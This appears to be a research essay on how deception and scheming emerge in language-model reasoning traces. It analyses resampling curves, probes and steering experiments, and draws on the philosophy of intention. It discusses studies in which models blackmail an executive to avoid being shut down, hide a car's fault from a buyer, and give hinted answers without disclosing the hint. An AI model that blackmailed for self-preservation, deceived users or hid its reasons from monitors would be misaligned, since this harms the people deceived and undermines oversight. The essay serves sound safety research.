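The contrast isn't absolute. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) describes human speakers as planning locally too, a few words at a time. They can still have a settled idea of the whole story, so this weakens the contrast only slightly. Bigelow and colleagues expect more forking when people improvise a story or think aloud, and they make a possible exception for models with a hidden chain of thought. Newer reasoning models sometimes correct their slips, as in the Qwen3-4B solution that recovered after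 "But wait".

Models also don't follow just any text placed in their reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives into reasoning that was heading for blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the next stretch of reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model itself had produced from the same prefix. The model's own sentences also led to larger changes in how often it resorted to blackmail. A model that simply built on whatever came last would respond to both kinds.

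A seemingly trivial token can also be part of a choice between open options. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a model that could tell either a holiday or a science-fiction story and associates "woke" with one and "awoke" with the other. The choice of verb then determines the story, even though the two words mean the same thing.

Nobody has shown that deception can depend on a parenthesis. Rewording juncture sentences without changing their meaning would test this. Ten rewordings with 50 continuations each would take only 500 continuations per juncture. If the deception rate stayed high after all ten, the sentence's meaning would matter, not its exact form. The model should write the rewordings, since handwritten text may have less effect just because it's out of place.

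### Does the content come back?

A sentence can contain a clear plan to deceive without being what made the plan likely. If a researcher removes the sentence and the model soon writes the same thing again, the plan was already likely before that sentence.

Macar and colleagues measure this as resilience. They resample from the position of a sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they count the content as having returned and resample again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds the content survives.

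They combine this with a measure called "counterfactual++ importance". Ordinary resampling removes a sentence once, so the sentence's effect looks small if the model repeats the idea two sentences later. The "++" version uses only continuations in which nothing similar to the sentence appears in the rest of the reasoning. The measure is the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes in those continuations and the distribution with the sentence in place.

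Their main test used a scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails. Alex learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at 5 p.m., that only he can stop this, and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and drew 100 continuations per sentence. A separate model classified the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

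Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes/no outcome with a probability of 50%. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are rationalisations more than causes. They add that their methods don't look inside the model, so the result doesn't show whether self-preservation plays a role there.

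Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. Macar and colleagues describe these sentences as points where the model commits to blackmail.

Part of that effect comes from the method. A model that blackmails someone usually writes down a plan first, so keeping only continuations that never contain such a plan removes most of the blackmail, wherever the model made the choice. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, because a model can plan blackmail without mentioning its own survival.

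Resilience also limits how far a sentence can move the resampled curve, because the limit on predictable sentences applies to content the model is likely to write at any later point, not just in the next sentence. Suppose the probability of a lie is 0.95 if a plan appears at any point and 0.05 if it never does. If the plan appears in 90% of continuations resampled from just before it, writing it raises the curve by only 0.09. If it appears in 20% of them, writing it raises the curve by 0.72. The most resilient plans must therefore be on flat parts of the curve, and whatever made them likely comes earlier, perhaps in the prompt.

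### Do internal states reflect the alternatives?

If a jump is a random choice between options that are still open, the model's activations should reflect those options before the jump. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for such activity in Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small model they prompted to reason step by step.

One of their questions is about a book that sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit. What is the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75? The model correctly worked out that the book had cost 25.00, so the answer is a 3% profit. But it then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss", and the distribution of answers shifted sharply from "3% profit" to "3% loss" at the word "loss". Much as in the "hole" example, the text already contained the figures for the right answer, but the model followed the wrong word.

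The researchers also tried to steer the model towards "3% profit" at each token. Steering worked fairly well until the word "loss" and hardly at all after it. Across token positions, its success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would have reached "3% profit" without steering. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model commits to an answer.

The text may have been the only thing that became fixed at that word. Every later token could draw on the written word "loss", which would make steering harder even if the model had no internal commitment beyond a representation of what it had written. The steering results also come from only four questions, with ten continuations per token.

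Their second experiment comes closer to testing for open options. On ten maths questions, they trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of activations, to predict the resampled distribution of answers at each token. They trained some probes on Llama's own activations and others on those of Gemma-2 2B, a different model reading the same text. The Gemma probes provide the kind of baseline that the juncture classifiers lacked. The average error, measured as KL divergence, was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85.

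Much of the information is therefore available to any model that reads the text, but Llama's own activations seem to contain somewhat more. The difference could also arise because Llama is the larger model. The probes were tested on held-out tokens, apparently from the same traces they were trained on. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar answer distributions, so a probe could do well by identifying roughly where a token falls in a familiar trace. Testing the probes on new questions would be more convincing.

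Even a perfect probe of this kind would show only that the model's state reflects the current odds. The experiment didn't test whether a probe could also predict that a fork is coming. That should be possible in principle, because the state could contain information that the next sentence will matter a lot. But no probe could reliably predict which way the fork will go, since that depends on random draws that haven't happened yet.

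## Does gradual drift mean accumulating evidence or a commitment spread over many steps?

Researchers can reword, remove or patch the sentence behind a jump. A drift has no single sentence behind it, and its curve alone doesn't show why it rises. In Trace B, the probability of a lie climbs from 0.20 to 1.00, and either kind of sentence below could produce that rise in the car seller's reasoning.

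| Accumulating reasons | Gradual commitment |
|---|---|
| "The fault doesn't show on short drives." | "I'll open with the low mileage." |
| "The buyer seems keen." | "Then I'll mention the new tyres." |
| "The car has stood on the lot for months." | "The reply should be short and upbeat." |

Each sentence on the left is a reason for or against hiding the fault, and the outcome depends on how those reasons add up. The sentences on the right describe a reply in which an admission about the gearbox would fit less and less well. They give no reason to hide anything, but each one slightly narrows what the model is likely to write next, and no single sentence settles the outcome.

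Real traces probably mix the two. (And some smooth rises need neither explanation, because selecting traces by their outcome or averaging many curves can produce them.)

### How each process makes a curve drift

Reasons add up most simply in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p(k)}{1-p(k)} = a + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i$$

Here $a$ is the starting point and $w_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th reason, which is negative if the reason favours honesty. If the curve starts at 0.20 and six reasons each have a weight of 0.6, it rises to 0.90, and its largest step is 0.15.

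For gradual commitment, suppose that at each sentence $i$ the model has a chance $h_i$ of turning to an honest reply for good. The probability of a lie after sentence $k$ is then the chance of passing all the remaining exits:

$$p(k) = \prod_{i=k+1}^{m} (1-h_i)$$

If ten sentences remain and there is a 15% chance of turning back at each, the curve starts at 0.20 and rises to 1 in steps no larger than 0.15.

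The two accounts predict similar curves for deceptive traces but different curves for honest ones. If the model takes an exit, the honest curve drops to 0 at once, as in the politician's losing campaigns. If reasons accumulate, the honest trace contains a series of considerations in favour of honesty, and the curve falls gradually. GPT-OSS-20B's frequent downward junctures look more like exits, though its high starting rate of deception could also explain them. Using only the starting states in Merrill and Srivastava's corpus where deception begins near 0.5 could remove that problem.

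### Many small chances of leaving the path

Bigelow and colleagues measured exits of this kind in GPT-3.5 with survival analysis, a method that statisticians developed for data such as the time until a patient dies or a machine fails. At each token of the base trace, the hazard is the total probability of the alternative tokens that would have changed the distribution of answers substantially:

$$h(t) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{prefix})\; \mathbf{1}\big[\,\lVert o_{t,w} - o_{t,w^*} \rVert > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

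In this formula $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers if the model writes token $w$ at position $t$, and $w^*$ is the token in the base trace. The survival rate is the chance of reaching the end of the trace without drawing any of those alternatives:

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1-h(t)\big)$$

(The paper prints this as one minus the product of the hazards, which would rise along the trace. Its graphs fall, as the standard formula does.)

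With a threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.6$, an alternative counts only if it changes the answer probabilities a lot. With two possible answers, each probability has to shift by more than 0.42. Even so, the average survival rate at the end of the trace was only 0.13 for MMLU and 0.33 for AQuA, with the other five tasks in between.

Survival can be low because of a few high-hazard tokens or many low-hazard ones. With the 5% cut-off for alternatives, the smallest possible hazard is 0.05, and 31 such tokens reduce survival to 0.20. Bigelow and colleagues plot three examples, all of which end below 0.30. The hazards mostly accumulate slowly, but in two of the traces a few tokens cause sharp drops, including "Mia", where the model could have written "Robin".

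So a model can be very likely to leave a path at some point without being likely to leave it at any particular token. Gradual commitment would also work this way, but these exits aren't final. An alternative that lowers an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.45 counts as leaving the path, even though 45% of its continuations still end in that answer. The survival rate is therefore not the probability of getting the same answer again.

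It's also unclear how far to trust the exact figures. CoinFlip's average survival rate of 0.20 is inconsistent with its answer being practically fixed from the first token. If an answer is nearly certain throughout, a counted alternative could only make it less likely, by at least 0.42, and not taking that alternative would raise the curve by at least 0.42 times the alternative's probability. For a survival rate of 0.20, the hazards have to sum to at least 0.80, so the curve would have to climb by at least 0.34, which is impossible if the answer is nearly certain from the start.

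An apparent exit may result from weighting the continuations by probability. A very short continuation has few token probabilities to multiply, so it can outweigh the other 29. If it ends in an unusual answer, an ordinary token will look like an exit.

### Four tests

Survival analysis counts exits but doesn't show whether the text between them consists of reasons. To find that out, researchers have to change the text or the model reading it.

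| Test | If reasons accumulate | If commitment is gradual | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the sentences | The final probability hardly changes | It changes, because early sentences determine which later ones fit | Apparently not with resampled curves |
| Correct an early premise later on | The curve falls by about as much as the premise had raised it | The curve hardly falls | Only in related forms |
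| Paraphrase the text | The curve stays the same | It falls if the commitment lay in the wording | Yes, but apparently not with deception curves |
| Give the text to another model | The curve rises similarly if that model accepts the reasons | It rises less if the commitment depends on the first model's habits | Yes, with exam questions |

The result of each of these tests could have another explanation. For example, shuffling can make the reasoning incoherent, and the curve might fall just because the model no longer continues the text in its usual way. Reordering works best with sentences that make sense on their own, like the three reasons in the first table. Testing ten orders with 50 continuations each would take 500 continuations per trace.

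Paraphrasing can only detect commitment that depends on exact words. "I'll open with the low mileage" and "First, the low mileage" narrow the reply equally, so swapping one for the other would leave the curve unchanged whether the model is accumulating evidence or committing gradually. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues both paraphrased models' reasoning and added mistakes to it to see how the models' predictions changed. They were asking whether the stated reasoning is the model's actual reasoning, which is a slightly different question, because a model could depend entirely on its written text and still be following a path set by that text more than weighing reasons.

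The closest experiment to premise correction for harmful behaviour is by Macar and colleagues, who inserted doubts and ethical concerns into reasoning that was heading for blackmail. When the inserted sentences came from the model's own resampled text, some of them reduced the blackmail rate by up to 100%. In those cases, the earlier sentences had not irreversibly committed the model to blackmail. But the insertions questioned the plan in general ("But is that ethical?") rather than correcting a particular fact, so we can't tell from them whether correcting a false premise would lower the curve by exactly as much as the premise had raised it.

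Macar and colleagues' résumé study comes close to testing wording and order together. Qwen3-8B wrote 500 reasoning traces for each combination of résumé and candidate name. The researchers continued every trace once from each sentence, sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning, and calculated each cluster's average effect on the rate of interview offers. Clusters had similar effects across traces. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified strongly favoured rejection, and remarks unrelated to the job, such as noting that the candidate spoke English and Spanish, often made an offer less likely too.

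That favours accumulating reasons, though not necessarily good ones, since the wording and surrounding text vary within a cluster while the meaning stays roughly the same. The candidate's name also seemed to affect the outcome through these reasons. On average, differences in which clusters appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black women and White men, although the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Averaging over a cluster could still hide an effect of position. Comparing early and late occurrences of the same cluster would test this using the existing continuations, without shuffling any text.

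### Reasoning written under a hidden hint

The clearest experimental example of drift comes from another part of the same paper. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a distilled reasoning model, exam questions from MMLU with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions for which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each of these questions, they hand-picked one trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

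They then cut each trace after every sentence, placed the first part under the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. Because the prompt no longer included the professor's opinion, the hint could influence the continuations only through the sentences kept from the trace.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted part got longer, without a spike at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call the influence subtle, diffuse and cumulative. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a small independent replication, found that the average share across 28 of the original questions rose from 0.303 with no transplanted text to 0.993 with the whole trace.

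We can learn little about the hint from the size of that rise, because the researchers chose only traces that ended in the hinted answer. That selection guarantees a rise but not a gradual one, so the shape is more informative. A good control would be to cut and continue unhinted traces that ended in the same wrong answer. Since that answer's starting share is about 0.30, the original 100 unhinted runs per question should include about 30 such traces. If their curves rose just as gradually, the gradual shape would be a feature of the model's reasoning in general, not of hidden hints.

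*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier post about the same experiment, gives separate evidence that the hint changes which sentences the model writes. It reports that the sentences that most increased the share of hinted answers also tended to be the ones the hint had made most likely. In the post's example, the hint raises the chance of a supporting sentence from 5% to 10%. If a trace has twenty opportunities for such a sentence, the chance of at least two rises from 26% to 61%, even though the change at each point would be hard to notice.

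Some of these nudges add reasons for an answer, for example by affecting which fact the model recalls. Others make the model less likely to reconsider. The word "Wait", which this model often uses to start correcting itself, appeared 30% less often under a hint. The researchers tested whether interference with error correction explained the whole effect. They found that it contributed, but they found no evidence that it was the full explanation. Both added reasons and reduced self-correction therefore seem to contribute to this drift.

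Macar and colleagues describe the result as genuine but biased reasoning, rather than a model inventing a justification for an answer it already has. They point out that hints usually don't change the answer, which would be odd if the model simply adopted the hinted answer and argued for it. In informal tests described in the post, stronger models that could easily answer the questions on their own often accepted the flawed reasoning.

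### The same text in smaller models

The replication gave the 14B model's reasoning to two much smaller models, again without the hint and with 100 continuations per cut.

| Model continuing the text | Questions | Hinted answer without the text | Hinted answer after the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B (original) | 28 | 0.303 | 0.993 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-1.5B | 36 | 0.287 | 0.925 |
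| Qwen3-1.7B | 36 | 0.306 | 0.771 |

The text's influence clearly doesn't depend on the habits of the model that wrote it. But these final figures can't distinguish reasons from commitment, because by the last sentence the reasoning normally includes its conclusion, which a model may just repeat. It would be better to compare models at the middle of the curve.

A more useful control in the replication used transplanted traces in which the 14B model had reached the right answer without a hint, this time with 25 continuations per cut. For the 1.5B model, correct reasoning raised the share of right answers by 0.57, while hinted reasoning had raised the share of hinted answers by 0.63. The model followed both kinds of text on 29 of 35 questions. A model that weighed reasons well should respond more to the better argument, so this looks like path-following, although a model this small may be unable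 to tell good arguments from bad.

Qwen3-1.7B's answers were harder to change with transplanted text. On 7 of the 35 questions, it gave the hinted answer only about 15% of the time, even when given the whole hinted trace. On 6 others, it resisted the correct reasoning. The author found that resistance depended on the model's starting preferences. On the 7 questions where it resisted the hinted trace, it had given the hinted answer 1% of the time without transplanted text.

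Where Qwen3 "resisted" the reasoning for the hinted answer, that answer's rise from 1% to 15% multiplied its odds by about 17. On the 18 questions where Qwen3 followed both kinds of reasoning, the hinted answer rose from 41% to 96%, which multiplied its odds by about 35. The effect on the odds was therefore about half as large where Qwen3 resisted, and most of the gap between 15% and 96% comes from the different starting points. Accumulating reasons would produce this pattern, with the same considerations added to different prior views. The pattern is weaker for correct reasoning, which multiplied the odds by about 6 where Qwen3 resisted it and by about 66 where Qwen3 followed both kinds, so starting preferences don't explain everything. These are rough calculations from averages over a handful of questions.

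The replication has other limits, which its author acknowledges. All the questions came from a set chosen because hints could sway the 14B model. The 1.5B model is from the same family and may share its weaknesses. The program that extracted answers missed about 6% of Qwen3's answers overall and over half on three questions. The small models received the questions in a different format from the original.

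### Steps and ramps in single neurons

Neuroscientists have argued for years over how to distinguish gradual from sudden changes in individual decisions. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction with an eye movement. As the monkey decides, the firing rate of neurons in its brain's lateral intraparietal area (LIP), averaged across trials, ramps up or down. Researchers had long interpreted this ramp as accumulating evidence. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) pointed out that sudden steps at different times on different trials would produce the same average. They fitted a ramp model and a step model to individual trials from 40 neurons, and the step model fitted better for 31.

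Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, replied that the comparison was unfair, since the steps could happen at any time but the ramps all had to start at the same moment. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, simulated neurons that ramped and found a second bias. The original method classified nearly all of them correctly, but it strongly favoured steps when the simulation added a constant 10 spikes per second to reflect the activity real neurons have even when their rate is low. In the method's ramp model, a falling rate could only keep falling towards zero, so every late spike counted as evidence against a ramp.

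*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* used a more realistic model of spiking and again found that more neurons fitted steps than ramps. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023) recorded up to 203 neurons at once, and the combined activity in single decisions resembled a random walk with a trend. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* uses a model that includes both gradual and sudden change, in which evidence accumulates up to a bound and then all the recorded neurons switch to a state of commitment. A reasoning trace could have the same structure, with a long drift that ends in a juncture.

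Researchers who fit steps and drifts to individual resampled curves could easily repeat the mistake of using ramps that can't level off. A straight line in probability doesn't flatten near 0 or 1, so a step will often fit a smooth S-shaped drift better than the line does. A straight line in log-odds avoids this because it flattens near 0 and 1 when converted to probability. The drift should also be allowed to start anywhere in the trace, as the step is. Before applying the method to real data, researchers should simulate both kinds of curve with 50 continuations per prefix and check that the method can tell them apart.

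Shadlen and colleagues also cite an experiment that could help distinguish accumulating evidence from gradual commitment. Monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each a separate piece of evidence with its own strength. Firing rates changed after each shape according to its strength. If many neurons had already stepped, later shapes would have had less effect than earlier ones, but they did not.

For the car seller, a researcher could insert the same consideration, such as "She has asked directly, so she would want to know", at different points. It should lower the log-odds of a lie by about the same amount early and late if reasons simply accumulate, but by less the later it comes if the model is gradually committing itself. With 200 continuations from just before the insertion and 200 from just after, the standard error of the shift is about 0.2 when the probability of a lie is near one half,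 which is small enough to detect a weight of 0.6.

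## Could scheming be a choice made at one point in the text?

Inserting the same consideration early and late in a trace can show whether the model's course becomes harder to change. It can't settle whether the model chose anything, because that depends on what a choice is. The philosophy of action offers two useful accounts. One treats a decision as a momentary event, and the other describes how an intention works once someone has formed it.

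### Deciding and intending

In *Free Will and Science*, Mele describes deciding to do something as the momentary mental action of forming an intention to do it. Deliberation may lead up to a decision, but it takes time and isn't itself the decision. Wanting isn't deciding either, since someone who wants both to meet friends at noon and to go to a class at noon still has to choose between them. Mele also believes every decision is partly a response to uncertainty about what to do. In his example, Al unlocks his office door every morning out of habit, acquiring the intention to unlock it without deciding to. If he heard a fight inside, he might stop, consider walking away, and then decide.

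In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman describes how an intention affects what a person does after forming it. His example is a plan to fly home on Sunday evening. He then has to decide how to get to the airport, and the plan combines with his other plans to rule out some options, such as an afternoon limousine that would clash with meeting a friend. He won't keep reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday, though he may change the plan if something relevant changes. When the time comes, the intention normally controls what he does.

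Mele's account suggests looking for a point in a reasoning trace where an open question is settled, and Bratman's suggests reading what comes after it. If the car seller has formed an intention to hide the gearbox fault, then in the sentences that follow, the seller should work out how to hide it and pass over options that would reveal it, such as offering the service record, without repeatedly reconsidering whether to hide it.

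### A choice made at one sentence

Trace A fits Mele's account well. Four out of five continuations resampled from before the fifth sentence are honest, most of those resampled from after it are deceptive, and the sentence itself states a plan. The lie comes three sentences later, which is consistent with the account because Mele distinguishes decisions to act now from decisions to act later, and a plan for the final reply is a decision to act later.

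However, the 0.3 rule for commitment junctures doesn't test whether the outcome is settled. A rise from 0.10 to 0.45 passes, although honesty is still the more likely outcome. A better test of this would also require the curve to stay high, say above 0.8, for the rest of the trace. Trace A passes that test at its fifth sentence.

A harder problem is that a choice to lie isn't necessarily a choice to scheme. Suppose the model had already decided to sell the car by means the dealer has forbidden. On Bratman's account, it would then need to work out how, and it might choose to hide the fault. The jump would mark where it chose that method, but it would have chosen to scheme earlier, perhaps on a flat part of the deception curve. The curve could be flat there because the model could still have cheated in some way that doesn't count as deceiving the buyer.

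### A choice spread through the trace

Some philosophers deny that an intention is a mental state that begins at a particular moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a view, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe and developed by Michael Thompson, on which intending to do something means already being in the process of doing it, even if one has barely begun. Someone walking home intends to get home throughout the walk and doesn't make that choice at any single step. Similarly, a car seller that leads with the low mileage, moves on to the new tyres and keeps the reply short could be concealing the fault throughout the reply, without choosing to at any one point.

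This view can't count everything that precedes a lie as part of the lie, or every deceptive trace would contain a choice spread over all its sentences. A smaller act is part of the larger one only if it happens because of it. To test this, a researcher could delete the gearbox fault from the prompt. If the model still leads with the mileage just as often, that sentence is ordinary salesmanship. If it does so much less often, the sentence is plausibly part of the concealment.

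On this view, an outcome label can also miss an attempt at deception. A person can be crossing the road even if a car hits them at the first step. Similarly, a model could be in the middle of deceiving someone and then abandon the attempt in its last sentence, and the trace would be labeled "honest".

*Why2Speak* (2026) offers some evidence against gradual decisions, though not about deception. It studies models that can act or abstain, and probes their activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning and at its end. It concludes that the decision forms late rather than gradually. But four measurements can't distinguish a jump at one sentence from a drift over the last quarter of the reasoning.

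### A choice settled before the first word

Suppose the car seller's curve starts at 0.97 and stays there. Almost every run from the bare prompt ends in the lie, so the explanation has to be in the prompt and the model's weights. The model may still need to reason before it lies, just as it may need to work through a multiplication that it performs in every run, but differences between traces have little effect on the outcome.

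The largest set of deception curves can't show how common this is. Merrill and Srivastava kept only starting states that gave them both an honest trace and a deceptive one, so their corpus contains no state from which the model always lies.

The best evidence for early decisions concerns a different kind of behaviour, namely whether a model calls an external tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the reasoning began. The probes predicted the eventual action with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

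These are high scores for a probe that can't predict random draws. The activations before the first word are the same on every rerun of a prompt, so the probe can only learn how likely each action is. If the starting probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a perfect probe would reach an AUROC of only 0.83. The measured values therefore imply that many of the curves for tool calls would start close to 0 or 1. Some could still start near the middle, since a perfect probe would reach 0.95 even if about a third of the prompts were even coin tosses and the rest were settled, split equally between the two outcomes.

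It's less clear that the probes detected decisions. One of the benchmarks combines simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that no available tool fits. A probe could do well there by detecting whether a tool fits the request, which is a reason to call the tool but not yet a decision to call it. On Merrill and Srivastava's pairs, a probe of this kind would score exactly 0.5, because both traces in a pair start from the same activations.

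Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models along the direction that separates the two actions. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the actions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. This shows that the direction affects behaviour, but the researchers steered throughout the reasoning as well as on the prompt. To show that the initial state fixes the action, they would have to steer only before the model's first word.

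The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered later. The information was probably harder to read from the activations at that position. The models may instead have been reconsidering the decision, but that is less likely because a longer prefix leaves, on average, less uncertainty about the outcome.

How much is settled in advance depends on the task. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five instruction-tuned models just before they reasoned about yes/no questions. For questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model. For logical deduction, where the models benefited most from reasoning, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

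Even the predictable answers could change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its correct answers. An intention in Bratman's sense can change in response to new considerations, but one that changes this easily is a weak commitment.

### A high, flat curve without an early choice

An outcome can be almost certain before the model's internal state contains it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. The model solved 98.7% of them after writing out its reasoning, so the resampled curve for the right answer would start at about 0.99 on average. But a probe on the model's internal state before it began reasoning identified the answer 17.8% of the time, slightly below the 18.0% expected by chance.

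A probe can miss information, but the simplest explanation is that the model hadn't worked out the answer yet. The prompt and weights made it almost certain that the model would find the answer, much as a competent clerk who hasn't yet seen a column of figures is almost certain to add it up correctly. Similarly, a model could be certain to lie because its reasoning reliably produces a reason to. The curve would then be high and flat even if the model settled on the lie halfway through every trace.

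Han and colleagues also show why probes in the middle of a trace are hard to interpret. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. A probe that seems to detect an early decision may therefore be detecting information about the next word. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning about exam questions, however, probes identified the final answer more accurately than the next candidate. The model, the task and the probe all differed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

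Mele discusses a similar problem in Benjamin Libet's experiments on human volition. Libet found brain activity that began about 550 milliseconds before people flexed their wrists, and about 350 milliseconds before they reported being aware of an urge or decision to flex. He concluded that the brain decides unconsciously. Mele replies that the early activity may be a possible cause of a later decision rather than the decision itself. Libet's equipment saved recordings only when a muscle moved, so nobody knows how often the same activity occurred without a movement. Similarly, researchers who look for early signs of a lie only in traces that end in a lie can't tell how often those signs appear in traces that don't.

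An early cause doesn't make a later decision irrelevant. Mele points out that lighting a fuse and the fuse's later burning both cause the explosion. Likewise, a prompt can make a lie very likely by making the model very likely to decide to lie.

If the outcome is settled from the start, Mele's account implies that the model doesn't decide. It resembles Al at his office door, who acts on an intention without having had to decide. Such scheming would be a standing feature of how the model responds to a certain kind of prompt.

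One curve can't show how much of that feature comes from the prompt and how much from the weights. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts in 400 scenarios in which an agent had a harmless short-term task. Adding a long-term goal, such as self-preservation, increased scheming more than any other factor tested in all five agents. Some agents also schemed without such a goal, so the prompt isn't the whole explanation. The study kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed when given a goal and a light hint, so the goal's effect is probably smaller in scenarios not selected this way.

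### A choice that no single trace contains

A model might also choose how often to bluff. A card player who always bluffs or never bluffs is easy to exploit, so a good player chooses a rate and leaves the occasions to chance. If a model bluffs in 20% of its runs from the same position, each trace contains either a bluff or an honest play, and only many runs together show the rate. This fits the view of Macar and colleagues that a trace is one draw from a distribution.

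If the model compensated for obstacles, that would be stronger evidence of a policy than a stable rate, since a die also rolls sixes at a stable rate without aiming at anything. Suppose the car seller lies in 20% of runs, and that half of those lies deny the fault and half invent a recent repair. A researcher could rule out the invented repair by changing the scene so that the buyer has already seen the repair records. If the two lies are separate habits, the rate should roughly halve. If the model is aiming at concealment, it should deny the fault more often or find another way to hide it, and the rate should return towards 20%.

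The distribution is the right place to look for a tendency to scheme, but finding out how a model carries out a particular deception still requires looking at the trace. Two models could lie equally often, one after careful planning and the other through careless wording, and the difference would only be visible in individual traces. Individual traces also matter because a buyer gets only one reply, and a monitor that could stop the lie has only one trace to check.

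### From deceptive acts to scheming

The deception labels don't measure scheming, so they don show which of these possibilities applies to it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) divides the claim that AI systems scheme into several parts. The table compares each part with what Merrill and Srivastava's car-seller label records.

| Part of the claim | What the label shows |
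|---|---|
| The model has a goal that conflicts with what people want | Nothing. The scenario supplies the motive to make a sale |
| It pursues that goal without instructions to do so | The prompt doesn't ask for deception, but the role rewards it |
| It hides the goal, or what it does to reach it | It hides a fault from the buyer, but not necessarily anything from its overseers |
| It knows that it is an AI system and may try to influence its training | Nothing |

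The label is reliable for counting deceptive acts, but it doesn't record any goal that lasts beyond the sale. The four models are also small (7 to 20 billion parameters), and larger models may plan further ahead.

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. When the psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. A sentence like "I'll hide the fault" is just as easy to over-interpret, especially when the scenario all but prompts the model to write it.

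Testing for scheming would require longer episodes, partly to measure whether the deception persists. After the lie, the buyer could ask about something else, and the dealer could then request a report on the sale. A model that still hides the fault may have a lasting goal, or it may just be staying consistent with what it said earlier. A control experiment would insert the same lie into a conversation where the model had been about to answer honestly. If the model defends the inserted lie equally well, the persistence comes from the text already in the conversation.

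Another test is to interrupt the plan. The researcher could make the "conceal issue" action unavailable for one turn, or have the buyer change the subject, and see whether the model later returns to hiding the fault or finds a new way to do it. Merrill and Srivastava's brief steering doesn't settle this, because it may not have interrupted the plan. It also matters when a model stops pursuing a goal. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) proposes a formal theory for artificial agents that defines commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. If the car seller's goal is a sale, it should have no reason to keep hiding the fault from a buyer who has definitely gone elsewhere.

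Finally, different acts would have to serve the same aim. Suppose the model lies to the buyer in 20% of runs and falsifies the dealer's records in 20%. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in 4% of runs. If they happen together in 15%, something connects them. To check whether that connection is the aim of selling the car, the researcher could introduce a buyer who wants a car to repair and doesn't mind the fault. If it is, both deceptions should become rare, because the model can sell the car without them.

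A resampled curve could use such an episode as its outcome. The label would be "scheming" only if the model lied, returned to the plan after an interruption and kept it from the dealer. The episode either happens or doesn't, so the martingale property still holds. The new curve might jump at a different sentence than the curve for the lie alone does, and that sentence would be a much better candidate for a choice to scheme.

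### Is it the model's own choice if a rerun would reverse it?

When the model continues Trace A from its fourth sentence, four out of five continuations are honest. That seems to count against calling the lie the model's own. The honest and deceptive continuations come from the same weights and preceding text, and differ only in the random numbers used for sampling. Nothing about the model explains why this run ended in a lie, so holding the model responsible for it looks like holding someone responsible for another person's coin toss.

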